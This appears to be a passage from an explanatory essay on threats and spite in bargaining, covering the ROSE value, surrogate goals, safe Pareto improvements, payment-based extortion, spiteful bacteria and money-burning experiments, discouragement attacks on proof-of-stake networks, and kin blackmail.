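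That is a problem for masters who give up their whips, but Anna doesn't have to give up her weapon. She loses nothing by keeping it ready while the agreement lasts, and Ben might not keep his promise if she gave it up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, among others, doubts that Gauthier can get the powerful to accept his baseline out of self-interest. The baseline also looks like a moral rule that Gauthier has assumed at the start, although he was supposed to derive morality from the bargain.

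### The ROSE value

A proposal from 2022 avoids moral terms and tries to remove the power of threats by looking only at payoffs. It is called the ROSE value, for random-order surplus extraction. With two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

1. A coin toss decides who goes first.
2. The first player commits to a single act. It cannot commit to a rule for punishing the other's reply.
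3. The second player would reply in its own interest, but the first can pay it to do something better for the two of them together. The most the first can extract is the highest total available after its act, minus what the second would have got by replying selfishly.
4. The second player then proposes the best plan overall, gives the first the amount it could have extracted and keeps the rest.

Averaging over the two orders gives

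Anna's value = half the highest total + half of (what Anna can extract − what Ben can extract).

In the example, if Anna and Ben both join the project, the total is 10 and Ben gets 5, so Anna can extract 5 by joining. If she commits to using the weapon instead, the total is −7 and Ben gets −6, so she extracts −1. Using the weapon lowers Ben's payoff by 11, but it lowers the total by 17. Ben can also extract 5 by joining, so each gets 5 whether or not Anna is armed.

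The inventor also claims that the ROSE value wastes nothing, gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone, and changes only slightly when payoffs change slightly. Another claimed property is that a player gains nothing from acquiring a button that only destroys some of another's payoff, whatever anyone else does. But the proof that no other solution has the desired properties covers only games in which one player can do nothing except pay the other. Nobody has yet proved that the extension to games without side payments always has a solution.

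This resistance to threats can leave a seller unpaid. For example, a baker has already baked a loaf that is worth $4 to a customer and nothing to him, and he can sell it or throw it away. Under the coco value, the customer pays $2. Under the ROSE value, she pays nothing, because he would gain nothing by throwing the loaf away, which makes his threat to do so worthless. If they negotiate before he spends $1 on ingredients, she pays $1 to cover them. Gauthier's baseline is more favorable to the baker. Without him, the customer would have had no bread, so his refusal to sell does not count as making her worse off, and he can bargain for half of the $4.

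The ROSE value is also vulnerable to conditional threats, which are carried out only if the target makes the choice the threatener opposes. Suppose Ben decides where a road will go. The northern route is worth 10 to him and nothing to Anna, and the southern route is worth 4 to each. The ROSE and coco values both give Ben 10 and Anna 0. Anna then learns how to ruin the northern route without losing anything herself, which would make it worthless to Ben too.

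If she commits to doing so, Ben would choose the southern route for himself and get 4 out of a total of 8, so she can now extract 4. Her ROSE value rises from 0 to 2, and Ben's falls to 8. The coco value gives them 5 each, so the threat gains her 2 under the ROSE value rather than 5. The ROSE value's inventor calls it resistant to threats rather than immune, and has looked for a version that also resists conditional threats. Conditional threats are difficult to exclude because their payoffs look much like those of conditional rewards, which bargainers need.

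### Why would the stronger side agree?

Anna gets 7.5 under the coco value and 5 under the ROSE value or Gauthier's baseline. Calling one of these solutions fair doesn't give her a reason to accept it.

A player has a reason to accept a ban on weapons if she might be the target next time. If she is equally likely to be the only one armed or the only one unarmed, she expects 5 with or without threats, so any cost of weapons or risk that bargaining breaks down makes a ban more attractive. If both players would otherwise pay 1 for a weapon, a ban saves each of them 1. But a player who is always the stronger one loses from a ban. If only Anna can build the weapon, she gets 6.5 after paying for it, compared with 5 under a ban. She would need compensation to give it up, and paying her not to arm would reward her for the threat she could have made.

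Ben can also give her a reason not to threaten by refusing, before she has committed, to take less than 5, which leaves her to choose between 5 and −1. Or he can refuse only some of the time, as in the ultimatum game, accepting 2.5 with a probability just below 71 per cent so that threatening earns her slightly less than 5. Either policy helps only if it influences her before she binds herself, so the dispute over who commits first returns. The ROSE value and Gauthier's baseline are therefore best seen as standards that targets could agree to defend, though the targets would still have to refuse worse offers.

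### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Another approach leaves the split unchanged and tries to remove the damage done when talks fail. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann develops an idea he credits to Caspar Oesterheld. The target adopts a new, otherwise meaningless goal and hopes that threateners will aim at that instead. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist then threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The target may still pay, but if it refuses, the extortionist carries out the threat by making the sphere, without killing anyone.

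Suppose Ben comes to dislike such a sphere as much as a loss of 6, and making one would reduce Anna's payoff by 1. If she threatens to make it, they still settle on 7.5 for Anna and 2.5 for Ben. If one negotiation in ten breaks down, Ben's expected payoff by his original standards rises from 1.65 to 2.25, because the breakdown no longer does him any real harm. Anna's stays at 6.65, so she has no reason to object.

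That is why Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be as neutral as possible for the threatener. If the sphere cost Anna 3 to make, threatening it would gain her only 1.5, so she would go back to the original threat. If it cost her nothing, she would take 8 instead of 7.5. Ben might accept this loss in exchange for safety, and he would come out ahead if more than one negotiation in 13 broke down. But cheaper threats also attract more threateners. If a change makes threats less profitable, threateners may try to discourage it by harming what the target originally cared about. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because new mining technology could make platinum cheap or industry could use up the supply.

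The surrogate goal must also not interfere with normal life. A goal about a rare object like the sphere meets this condition, and so does a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, although the target then needs a reliable way to tell threats from trade. No single attack should be able to harm both the surrogate and the original goal. Someone who adopted "prevent murder" as a surrogate for their own survival would gain nothing, because a death threat would target both.

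Even if the two goals are unrelated, the threatener can threaten both at once. In the example, Anna would lose 2 and Ben would lose 12 if she carried out both threats, so she would take the whole 10. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal unbounded, so that larger spheres are worse and a threatener who wants to raise the stakes will threaten to build a bigger sphere instead of threatening the original goal. This would keep Ben safer, but in Nash's model it would also let Anna increase her share by threatening ever bigger spheres. A surrogate goal works best if it replaces the old threat without increasing the total harm that the threatener can credibly threaten, and Baumann's proposal does not ensure this.

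The threatener also has to believe in the new goal. If Anna thinks Ben is pretending to care about spheres, she will threaten what he cared about before, and the surrogate goal won't help him. Once he really cares about spheres, he has a reason to keep it secret, so he should announce the change before making it. Baumann thinks a credible change would be easier for artificial agents, because others might be able to inspect or simulate them, and their designers could include the surrogate goal from the start. People can't easily choose what to care about, though he wonders whether anger at flag burning works a little like a surrogate goal for the safety of the country.

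Yudkowsky objects that such a goal would not last. An agent that really hates platinum spheres could protect itself by adopting yet another surrogate, or by removing this one so that nobody could use it in a threat. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes, perhaps by caring about keeping its new goals. A comment on his post suggests choosing a surrogate that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent, which would give the agent a reason to keep the goal even if nobody threatened it. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of treating threats against the surrogate as serious.

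Surrogate goals are harder to use when several targets share an interest. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one person, so an extortionist may still prefer to threaten Alice's life. To prevent this, the family would have to coordinate their surrogate goals so that they overlap in the same way as their original concerns.

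### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. In their model, players send representatives to play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions. The players want a change that is certain to leave none of them worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives play. Such a change is safe because the players don't have to estimate how likely the representatives are to clash.

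Suppose two negotiators are dividing 10. Each can insist on 7 or be flexible. If both are flexible, each gets 5. If only one insists, that negotiator gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both insist, they fight and each gets −6. In the equilibrium where both negotiators behave alike, each insists with probability 2/11, or about 18 per cent, and expects to get 4.64.

Making fights impossible would lower each side's expected payoff to 4.2, because negotiators who know that a clash will end the talks with 0 for each side insist 40 per cent of the time. The safe improvement is to have the negotiators bargain exactly as if a clash still meant −6, and then to end any clash without a fight. They still insist only 18 per cent of the time, and each side's expected payoff rises to about 4.83. Every outcome is either the same as before or better for both sides, so the improvement would be safe even if the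 18 per cent estimate were badly wrong.

A safe improvement relies on the negotiators playing the new game as they would have played the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that negotiators treat two games alike if they differ only in the names of the options, and that they never choose an option that is always worse than another. They show that, under such assumptions, finding a safe improvement can be computationally hard.

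Cheating is the more practical difficulty. If one side secretly tells its negotiator that clashes are harmless, that negotiator can always insist, and its side expects 5.73 instead of 4.83. The other side can foresee this, so both need a way to verify the instructions. This is difficult with human negotiators, who can receive private messages, but may be possible with computer programs that can read each other's code. In 2024, DiGiovanni and two co-authors studied such programs when they can also renegotiate after a clash. They found that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate, at least up to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. If the only efficient deals are the three in this example, that payoff would be 3 for each side.

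### Threatening to pay someone

All these remedies assume that the threatener promises to do damage. In the non-coercive extortion that Ramírez and colleagues described in July 2025, the threat is a promised payment. One of their examples starts with a game in which the players have no conflict:

| Payoffs (row player, column player) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

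Each player has a move that is best whatever the other does, and when both play these moves, each gets 10. An outsider then tells the row player, "Pay me 2, or I will pay the column player 3 whenever they choose Left." If the row player refuses, the column player gets 11 from Left and 10 from Right, so they switch to Left, and the row player's payoff falls to 6. Paying the fee leaves the row player with 8, so they pay, and the outsider never has to pay the column player.

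The outsider could charge any fee below 4 and must promise more than 2. At those limits, the gain from success and the loss from failure are the same as in the small threat game at the start, so the scheme breaks even when about a third of targets pay. As with other threats, the outsider has to be bound to the promise.

An extortioner can even threaten to pay the victim. Suppose the column player's payoffs in the top row are 6 for Left and 4 for Right, and all other payoffs stay the same. The column player tells the row player, "Pay me 2, or I will pay you 3 whenever you choose Top." With that bonus, Top becomes the row player's best move, and the column player responds with Left. The row player ends up with 7, including the bonus, but would have had 8 after paying the fee. The column player gains 2 if the threat works but falls from 10 to 3 if it fails, so the threat is worth making only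 if it works more than 78 per cent of the time.

Ramírez and colleagues calculate that an outsider could use the first method in 56.25 per cent of two-player games with two moves each, if the order of the payoffs is random. The second method works for an outsider in about 16.7 per cent. Games in which both players get their best outcome are the most vulnerable, because both have something to lose. These percentages cover possible games and don't measure how often real people face them. Ramírez and colleagues also assume that everyone is rational and self-interested and knows that the others are. They suggest that automatic contracts on blockchains, which are public digital ledgers, could make the promises binding, but they report no experiments or actual cases.

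Gauthier's baseline would exclude this kind of extortion, because the baseline depends on whether the extortioner makes the victim worse off, not on whether the means is a punishment or a reward. A surrogate goal would be less useful, because the harm comes from another player's ordinary response to money.

The victim has simpler defences that the model leaves out. When the extortioner threatens to pay the victim, the victim can publicly and irrevocably refuse the money, so its best move does not change. When the payment would go to the column player, the row player can outbid the extortioner. In the first example, the column player would gain only 1 by switching to Left, so the row player can pay it slightly more than 1 to stay at Right, which is less than the fee of 2. The extortioner can respond by promising more, but then it loses more if the victim refuses to pay the fee.

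## Players who gain from others' losses

Anna profits from her weapon without using it, and she would rather never use it. Other players do the damage every time and demand nothing, because their victims are also their competitors or because they like to see others lose. Since these players make no demand, their victims can neither give in nor refuse.

Biologists call this behaviour spite. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* explains that a spiteful individual, in the sense W. D. Hamilton gave the word in 1970, accepts a loss to cause another a larger one. Natural selection normally favours individuals that do well for themselves, so it is hard to see how spite could survive.

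### Getting ahead by losing less than others

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that harming oneself to harm rivals more can survive in small populations. Selection depends on how well an individual does compared with its rivals, and harming one rival lowers their average payoff noticeably in a small population but hardly at all in a very large one. An evolutionarily stable strategy in a small population therefore lowers rivals' payoffs as well as raising its user's own, and it does more to lower them the smaller the population is.

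Suppose an act lowers its user's payoff by c and lowers the payoff of one of the other N − 1 players by h. The others then lose h/(N − 1) on average, so the user gains ground on them if

h/(N − 1) > c.

With c = 1 and h = 5, this holds only in populations of five or fewer. If five players start with 10 each and one uses the act, that player falls to 9 while the average of the other four falls to 8.75. With six players, the others' average also falls to 9, so the user gains no relative advantage. With a hundred, the others' average falls only to about 9.95.

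If players choose their targets at random, the condition is the same no matter how many of them already use the act. The act can therefore spread to all five players. Each then loses 1 by using it and an average of 5 to the others, which leaves 4 instead of 10. A player who stops gets 5 on average, but the other four now get 5.25, so that player falls behind. Players who cared only about their own payoffs would all stop. Selection on relative success keeps the act in use, and it is also why extortioners do better in very small populations.

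Whether this is self-harm depends on whether one counts payoffs or descendants. If the next generation has room for only five individuals and parents fill the places in proportion to their payoffs, the first user's expected share rises from 20 per cent to 9/44, or about 20.5 per cent. It leaves more surviving descendants than it otherwise would, so the act is ultimately selfish. Under a stricter definition, an act is spiteful only if it reduces the number of descendants the actor leaves. By that definition, harming rivals at random is never spiteful when selection favours it.

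The relevant N is also sometimes the size of a local group of competitors rather than the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, point out that the standard model of selection rules out spite because it compares each strategy with the whole population. They propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. If two neighbours compete only with each other, N is 2, and an act puts the actor ahead whenever it hurts the neighbour more than it hurts the actor. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) found that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed local competition.

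Larger populations seem to reduce spite when competition is not local. In the ultimatum game simulations in *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spite became less common as the population grew, provided selection was strong.

### Bacteria that burst to poison their rivals

Many bacteria make toxins that kill other strains of their own or related species. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* explains that in Gram-negative bacteria, one of the two main groups, a cell releases its toxin by bursting, and so dies. Only a small fraction of cells do this at any time. Their clones are immune to the toxin and benefit when it kills competitors.

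This is close to Hamilton's prediction that spite could evolve if individuals directed it only at those less related to them than average. A burst cell leaves no descendants, but its toxin kills only cells that don't carry the same genes.

Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, modelled how the result depends on where bacteria compete. In one version, two cells chosen at random found each patch. Suppose that making the toxin slows a strain's growth by 1 per cent and that meeting it slows a sensitive strain's growth by 10 per cent. Their approximate formula gives the following advantage for the toxin producers:

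| Producers' share of the whole population | Competition only within each patch | Competition across the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.5% | −0.9% |
| 10% | +4.1% | 0 |
| 50% | +2.3% | +2.0% |

When toxin producers are rare and competition is global, almost all of the benefit from killing a neighbour goes to sensitive cells elsewhere. If competition is local instead, the producer in the same patch gets the benefit. Once producers are common, they gain under either kind of competition, because the toxin harms only their rivals.

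The team then tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They spread equal numbers of a producing strain and a sensitive strain over several tubes, then transferred the bacteria to fresh tubes five times. For local competition, each tube supplied the same number of colonies to the next round. For global competition, the team mixed all the tubes first, so tubes with more growth supplied more colonies.

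The producers increased under both kinds of competition when each tube contained both strains. When each tube contained only one strain and competition was global, the sensitive strain took over completely, because it grew faster and never met the toxin. Producers did better under local competition, but the effect tended to be larger in the single-strain tubes, where local competition only protected the slower-growing producers from being outgrown. The experiment therefore supports the claim that producers need victims nearby more strongly than the claim that local competition increases the benefit of killing them. The model also predicts little difference between the two kinds of competition when producers start at a share of one half.

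Inglis and colleagues say it is unclear whether a cell has to burst and die to release this particular toxin, though making the toxin did slow growth.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

People will also pay to make others poorer. In Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), 116 people, mostly students, played in anonymous groups of four. Everyone first placed bets. Two members of each group, chosen by alphabetical order, received more money to bet with and a gift afterwards. They ended this stage with about £11 on average, and the others with about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money. Burning £1 cost 2p to 25p, depending on the session, and could not earn the burner anything.

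In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of players paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings this way. Players destroyed about as much when it cost them 10p per pound as when it cost 2p, and noticeably less only at 25p.

At all of these prices, burning improved a player's relative standing. In a group of four, burning £1 of another player's money lowers the average of the other three by about 33p, so it helps the burner catch up at any price below that. A price above 33p would have better tested whether people will fall behind in order to hurt someone.

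But catching up with the average cannot be the only motive. Most players burned at least as much of the richest other player's money as of the second richest's. Players who had received no gifts also distinguished between money that others had won by betting and gifts from the experimenters. This looks more like a sense of fairness than pleasure in harm. Players who had received gifts burned a larger proportion of others' betting winnings than of their gifts, perhaps because they expected others to burn their money anyway.

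Burning was also free for players who expected to lose everything, because losses below a zero balance did not count. But similar shares of burners (26.3 per cent) and non-burners (27.5 per cent) in the main sessions ended up with negative balances, so this probably does not explain much of the burning.

A later experiment, reported in Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, removed both this loophole and the most direct reason for retaliation. Only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so that player could not lose money to the others. Almost half of the participants still burned money, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

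In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) tested whether people would destroy each other's money without any such grievance. Two players each received money and simultaneously chose how much of the other's to destroy. In a version where players could hide what they did behind random losses and neither had to fear retaliation, almost 40 per cent of decisions destroyed money. Destruction was rare when players had full information about each other's actions.

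Some people apparently want to do harm but dislike feeling responsible for it, so hiding from retaliation is not the whole explanation. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports a game, played only once, in which people could destroy another player's money by giving up some of their own. They did so significantly more often when chance might have destroyed the money anyway, even though that possibility gave them no strategic reason to. Similar motives may explain some of the punishment of generous people in public goods games.

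*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* describes this research as smaller and more varied than the research on kindness, so these rates are not a reliable measure of how spiteful people are in general. For someone who enjoys destroying other players' money, paying 25p for each pound destroyed can still be worthwhile.

### Driving others out of a network

A competitor can also accept losses until its rivals leave. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, analysed this strategy in his 2018 paper *Discouragement Attacks*. In a proof-of-stake network, participants deposit money, their "stake", for the right to help confirm transactions and earn rewards. An attacker reduces the other participants' rewards, even at some cost to itself, for instance by leaving their votes out of the blocks of transactions it produces. If enough of them give up, the attacker owns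 a larger share of the remaining stake.

Suppose a network pays out 100 a month in proportion to stakes, and an attacker holds 30 of the 100 units staked. It attacks for ten months at a cost of 10 a month, and then half of the others' 70 units leave. The attacker now holds 30 of the remaining 65 units and earns about 46 a month instead of 30, so it recovers its loss of 100 in a little over six months.

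This works only if the players who left stay away. Those who remain earn about 1.54 per unit instead of 1, which gives the others a good reason to return, as high prices do after a price war. If they all return when the attack ends, the attacker has lost 100 and gained nothing.

However, an attacker may want control more than income. In Ethereum, participants with more than a third of the stake can stop the network from finalising transactions. This attacker would pass that level once just over ten units had left, and might achieve its aim even if they left only briefly.

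Buterin measures such attacks by their griefing factor, which is the victims' loss divided by the attacker's, or h/c in the notation used for small populations. If the attack in the example costs the others 50 a month, the factor is 5. But an attacker that drives others out gains in absolute terms, so unlike the player in the group of five, it can profit even if it does not care about its relative position.

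### Blackmail among relatives

An animal can sometimes benefit from endangering itself without coming to harm. The biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that young birds scream for food because the noise may attract predators and their parents will feed them to keep them quiet. Kennedy and Radford (2020) develop this idea in *Kin Blackmail as a Coercive Route to Altruism*, asking whether adults could use a similar tactic on relatives other than their parents. A wasp founding a nest, for example, might lay more eggs than she can raise alone, so that her sister has to help or lose nieces and nephews.

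In one example, a foundress's relative would have five offspring by breeding alone but only one if she helped the foundress, so she would lose four by helping. The two are related by one half, so each extra offspring of the foundress counts half as much as one of the helper's own. Natural selection would therefore normally favor helping only if it gave the foundress more than eight extra offspring.

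Suppose the foundress can have ten offspring alone and 13 with help from a relative, who would give up four of her own to help. Each values the other's offspring at half her own. The three extra offspring are worth only 1.5 to the relative, so she refuses. The foundress then arranges matters so that she will have only 2.5 offspring on average without help. Helping would now add 10.5 offspring, worth 5.25 to the relative, so she helps. Compared with having ten offspring alone, the foundress gains three and loses the equivalent of two through her relative, a net gain of one.

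If her relative refuses anyway, she loses 7.5, so by the break-even formula she needs help about 88 per cent of the time. The scheme also fails if helpers often cannot remove the danger. In the cases Kennedy and Radford examined, blackmail was not worthwhile when helpers succeeded only half the time.

Kin blackmail, in which an individual risks harm to itself to make its relatives help, is a threat in the ordinary sense. In the model, it cannot spread among relatives who ignore the danger, but it can if they have already evolved to help kin in trouble. A spiteful bacterium, by contrast, does not need its victims to respond. The evidence for kin blackmail is still mostly theoretical, and good evidence would be hard to find because successful blackmailers rarely suffer the harm they risk.

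### An adversary who wants cooperation to fail

*Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an outsider who wants others to lose for its own sake. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma, and the outsider's payoff is the amount by which their combined payoff falls short of what they would get by cooperating. Unlike the burners who targeted the rich, the outsider does not care which player loses.

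The outsider changes how much the players care about each other. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each of them 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each values the other's payoff at less than a quarter of their own, both defect. If each values it at more than two thirds, both cooperate. Between those values, each wants to do whatever the other does. Hirota calls this range the fragile band, because the outsider can end cooperation just by making the players expect defection.

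The outsider may give up some payoff to keep the players in this band rather than end cooperation at once. In Hirota's example, ending cooperation now destroys gains worth 4, but the gains may grow so that ending it later would destroy 5. Causing the collapse lowers the outsider's payoff by 0.2 if the players are inside the band and by 0.4 if they have moved above it. Keeping them inside lowers it by 0.1 per period. If the gains have a three-quarters chance of growing each period, the outsider does best to keep the players in the band and wait, which is worth about 4.35, compared with 3.8 from an immediate collapse. If the chance is one third, the outsider does best to leave them alone and return when there is more to destroy.

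The delay depends on the odd assumption that the outsider collects its payoff only once, when cooperation collapses. An outsider who wanted the players to have as little as possible in every period would end cooperation immediately, since each period of waiting could give them a combined 8 instead of 4. In this example, paying to maintain fragility saves only 0.2 on the eventual collapse, and Hirota shows that the payment is never worthwhile if the players would stay in the band without it.

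The band does not exist in every prisoner's dilemma either. It exists only if the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator add up to no more than one player's payoff from mutual cooperation plus one player's payoff from mutual defection. The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this condition, because 5 + 0 is more than 3 + 1. Hirota calls the result "rational stagnation", but the players may cooperate fully for as long as the outsider waits. So the model explains why someone might keep a group vulnerable, but not why the group would do badly in the meantime.

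Hirota suggests that social media companies may behave like this outsider, since arguments between users keep them on the site. But such a company earns money from the arguments as they happen, whether or not it wants its users to lose. Hirota concedes that high engagement alone cannot show a preference for harm, and presents the outsider as an ideal type rather than a description of anyone in particular. In the model, the outsider also directly controls what the players care about, and they cannot notice or resist.

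### Why refusing does not deter such an agent

The small threat game from the beginning shows what changes when a threatener enjoys the damage. Suppose the payoffs there are sums of money, and let v be how much the threatener values each unit that the target loses, compared with a unit of its own money. These are the threatener's payoffs for three values of v:

| What happens | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 2 |
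|---|---|---|---|
| The target refuses and the threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does the damage | −1 | 3 | 18 |
| The target pays and the threatener does no damage | 4.4 | 6 | 12 |
| The target pays and the threatener does the damage anyway | 3.4 | 9 | 30 |

At 0.1, the threatener still loses by carrying out the threat, so refusal can work. But making threats breaks even when about 19 per cent of targets pay, rather than a third, so more targets have to refuse to make it unprofitable.

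Above 0.2, the threatener gains by doing the damage whatever the target does. A policy of refusal therefore cannot make the damage unprofitable, and paying helps only if something binds the threatener to stop afterwards. At 2, the threatener would rather the target refused and suffered the damage than paid and escaped it. The demand is then only a pretext, and working out the best reply to it does not address the target's real problem.

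### What can still limit the harm

If the target's reply makes no difference, the target or a third party has to change what the agent can do or what it loses by doing it.

Enlarging the population helps against players who want to get ahead of others. If harming one rival costs the user 1 and the rival 5 (c = 1, h = 5), adding a sixth player removes the advantage, provided that all six compete with one another. A larger population does not help if the act hurts every rival at once, because an act that costs its user 1 and each rival 5 puts the user 4 ahead in a group of any size. It also does not help against a player who values others' losses for their own sake, because that player has more people to harm.

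Limiting the harm that one player can do works more widely. In the group of five, a limit of 4 removes the relative gain. It also removes the incentive for an agent with v = 0.5 who must spend 2 to do any damage. An agent with v = 2 would stop only if the limit were 1, but a higher limit still reduces the damage it does. Such limits are also practical because nobody needs to know who the spiteful players are.

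Rules can also make harm cost the attacker more than the victim, which means a griefing factor below 1. Nobody can then get ahead of a rival by hurting them, even in a group of two, and only agents who care more about others' losses than about their own money will continue. Those agents will also do less damage before they run out of money. With 100 to spend, an agent can destroy 500 at a griefing factor of 5 but only 50 at a factor of one half. Zizzo and Oswald never charged more than 25p per pound destroyed, so their results don't show how many people would keep burning others' money at prices above a pound. A penalty also doesn't deter someone who has nothing left to lose.

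Penalizing only the party at fault requires knowing who did the harm. If a vote is missing from a block, it may be impossible to tell whether the voter failed to send it or the block's producer ignored it. Fining both equally keeps the griefing factor at 1, but it also penalizes an innocent participant every time.

Excluding the agent works whatever it values, because it can no longer reach its victims. But spiteful people are hard to identify, especially if they can make their actions look like accidents, as in Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment. Suppose ten members of a group of 1,000 are spiteful, and a test catches nine of them but also wrongly identifies 5 per cent of the others. The group would expel about 50 innocent members along with the nine. Also, if an accusation is enough to get someone expelled, a spiteful member can do great harm by making false accusations, while losing almost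 nothing.
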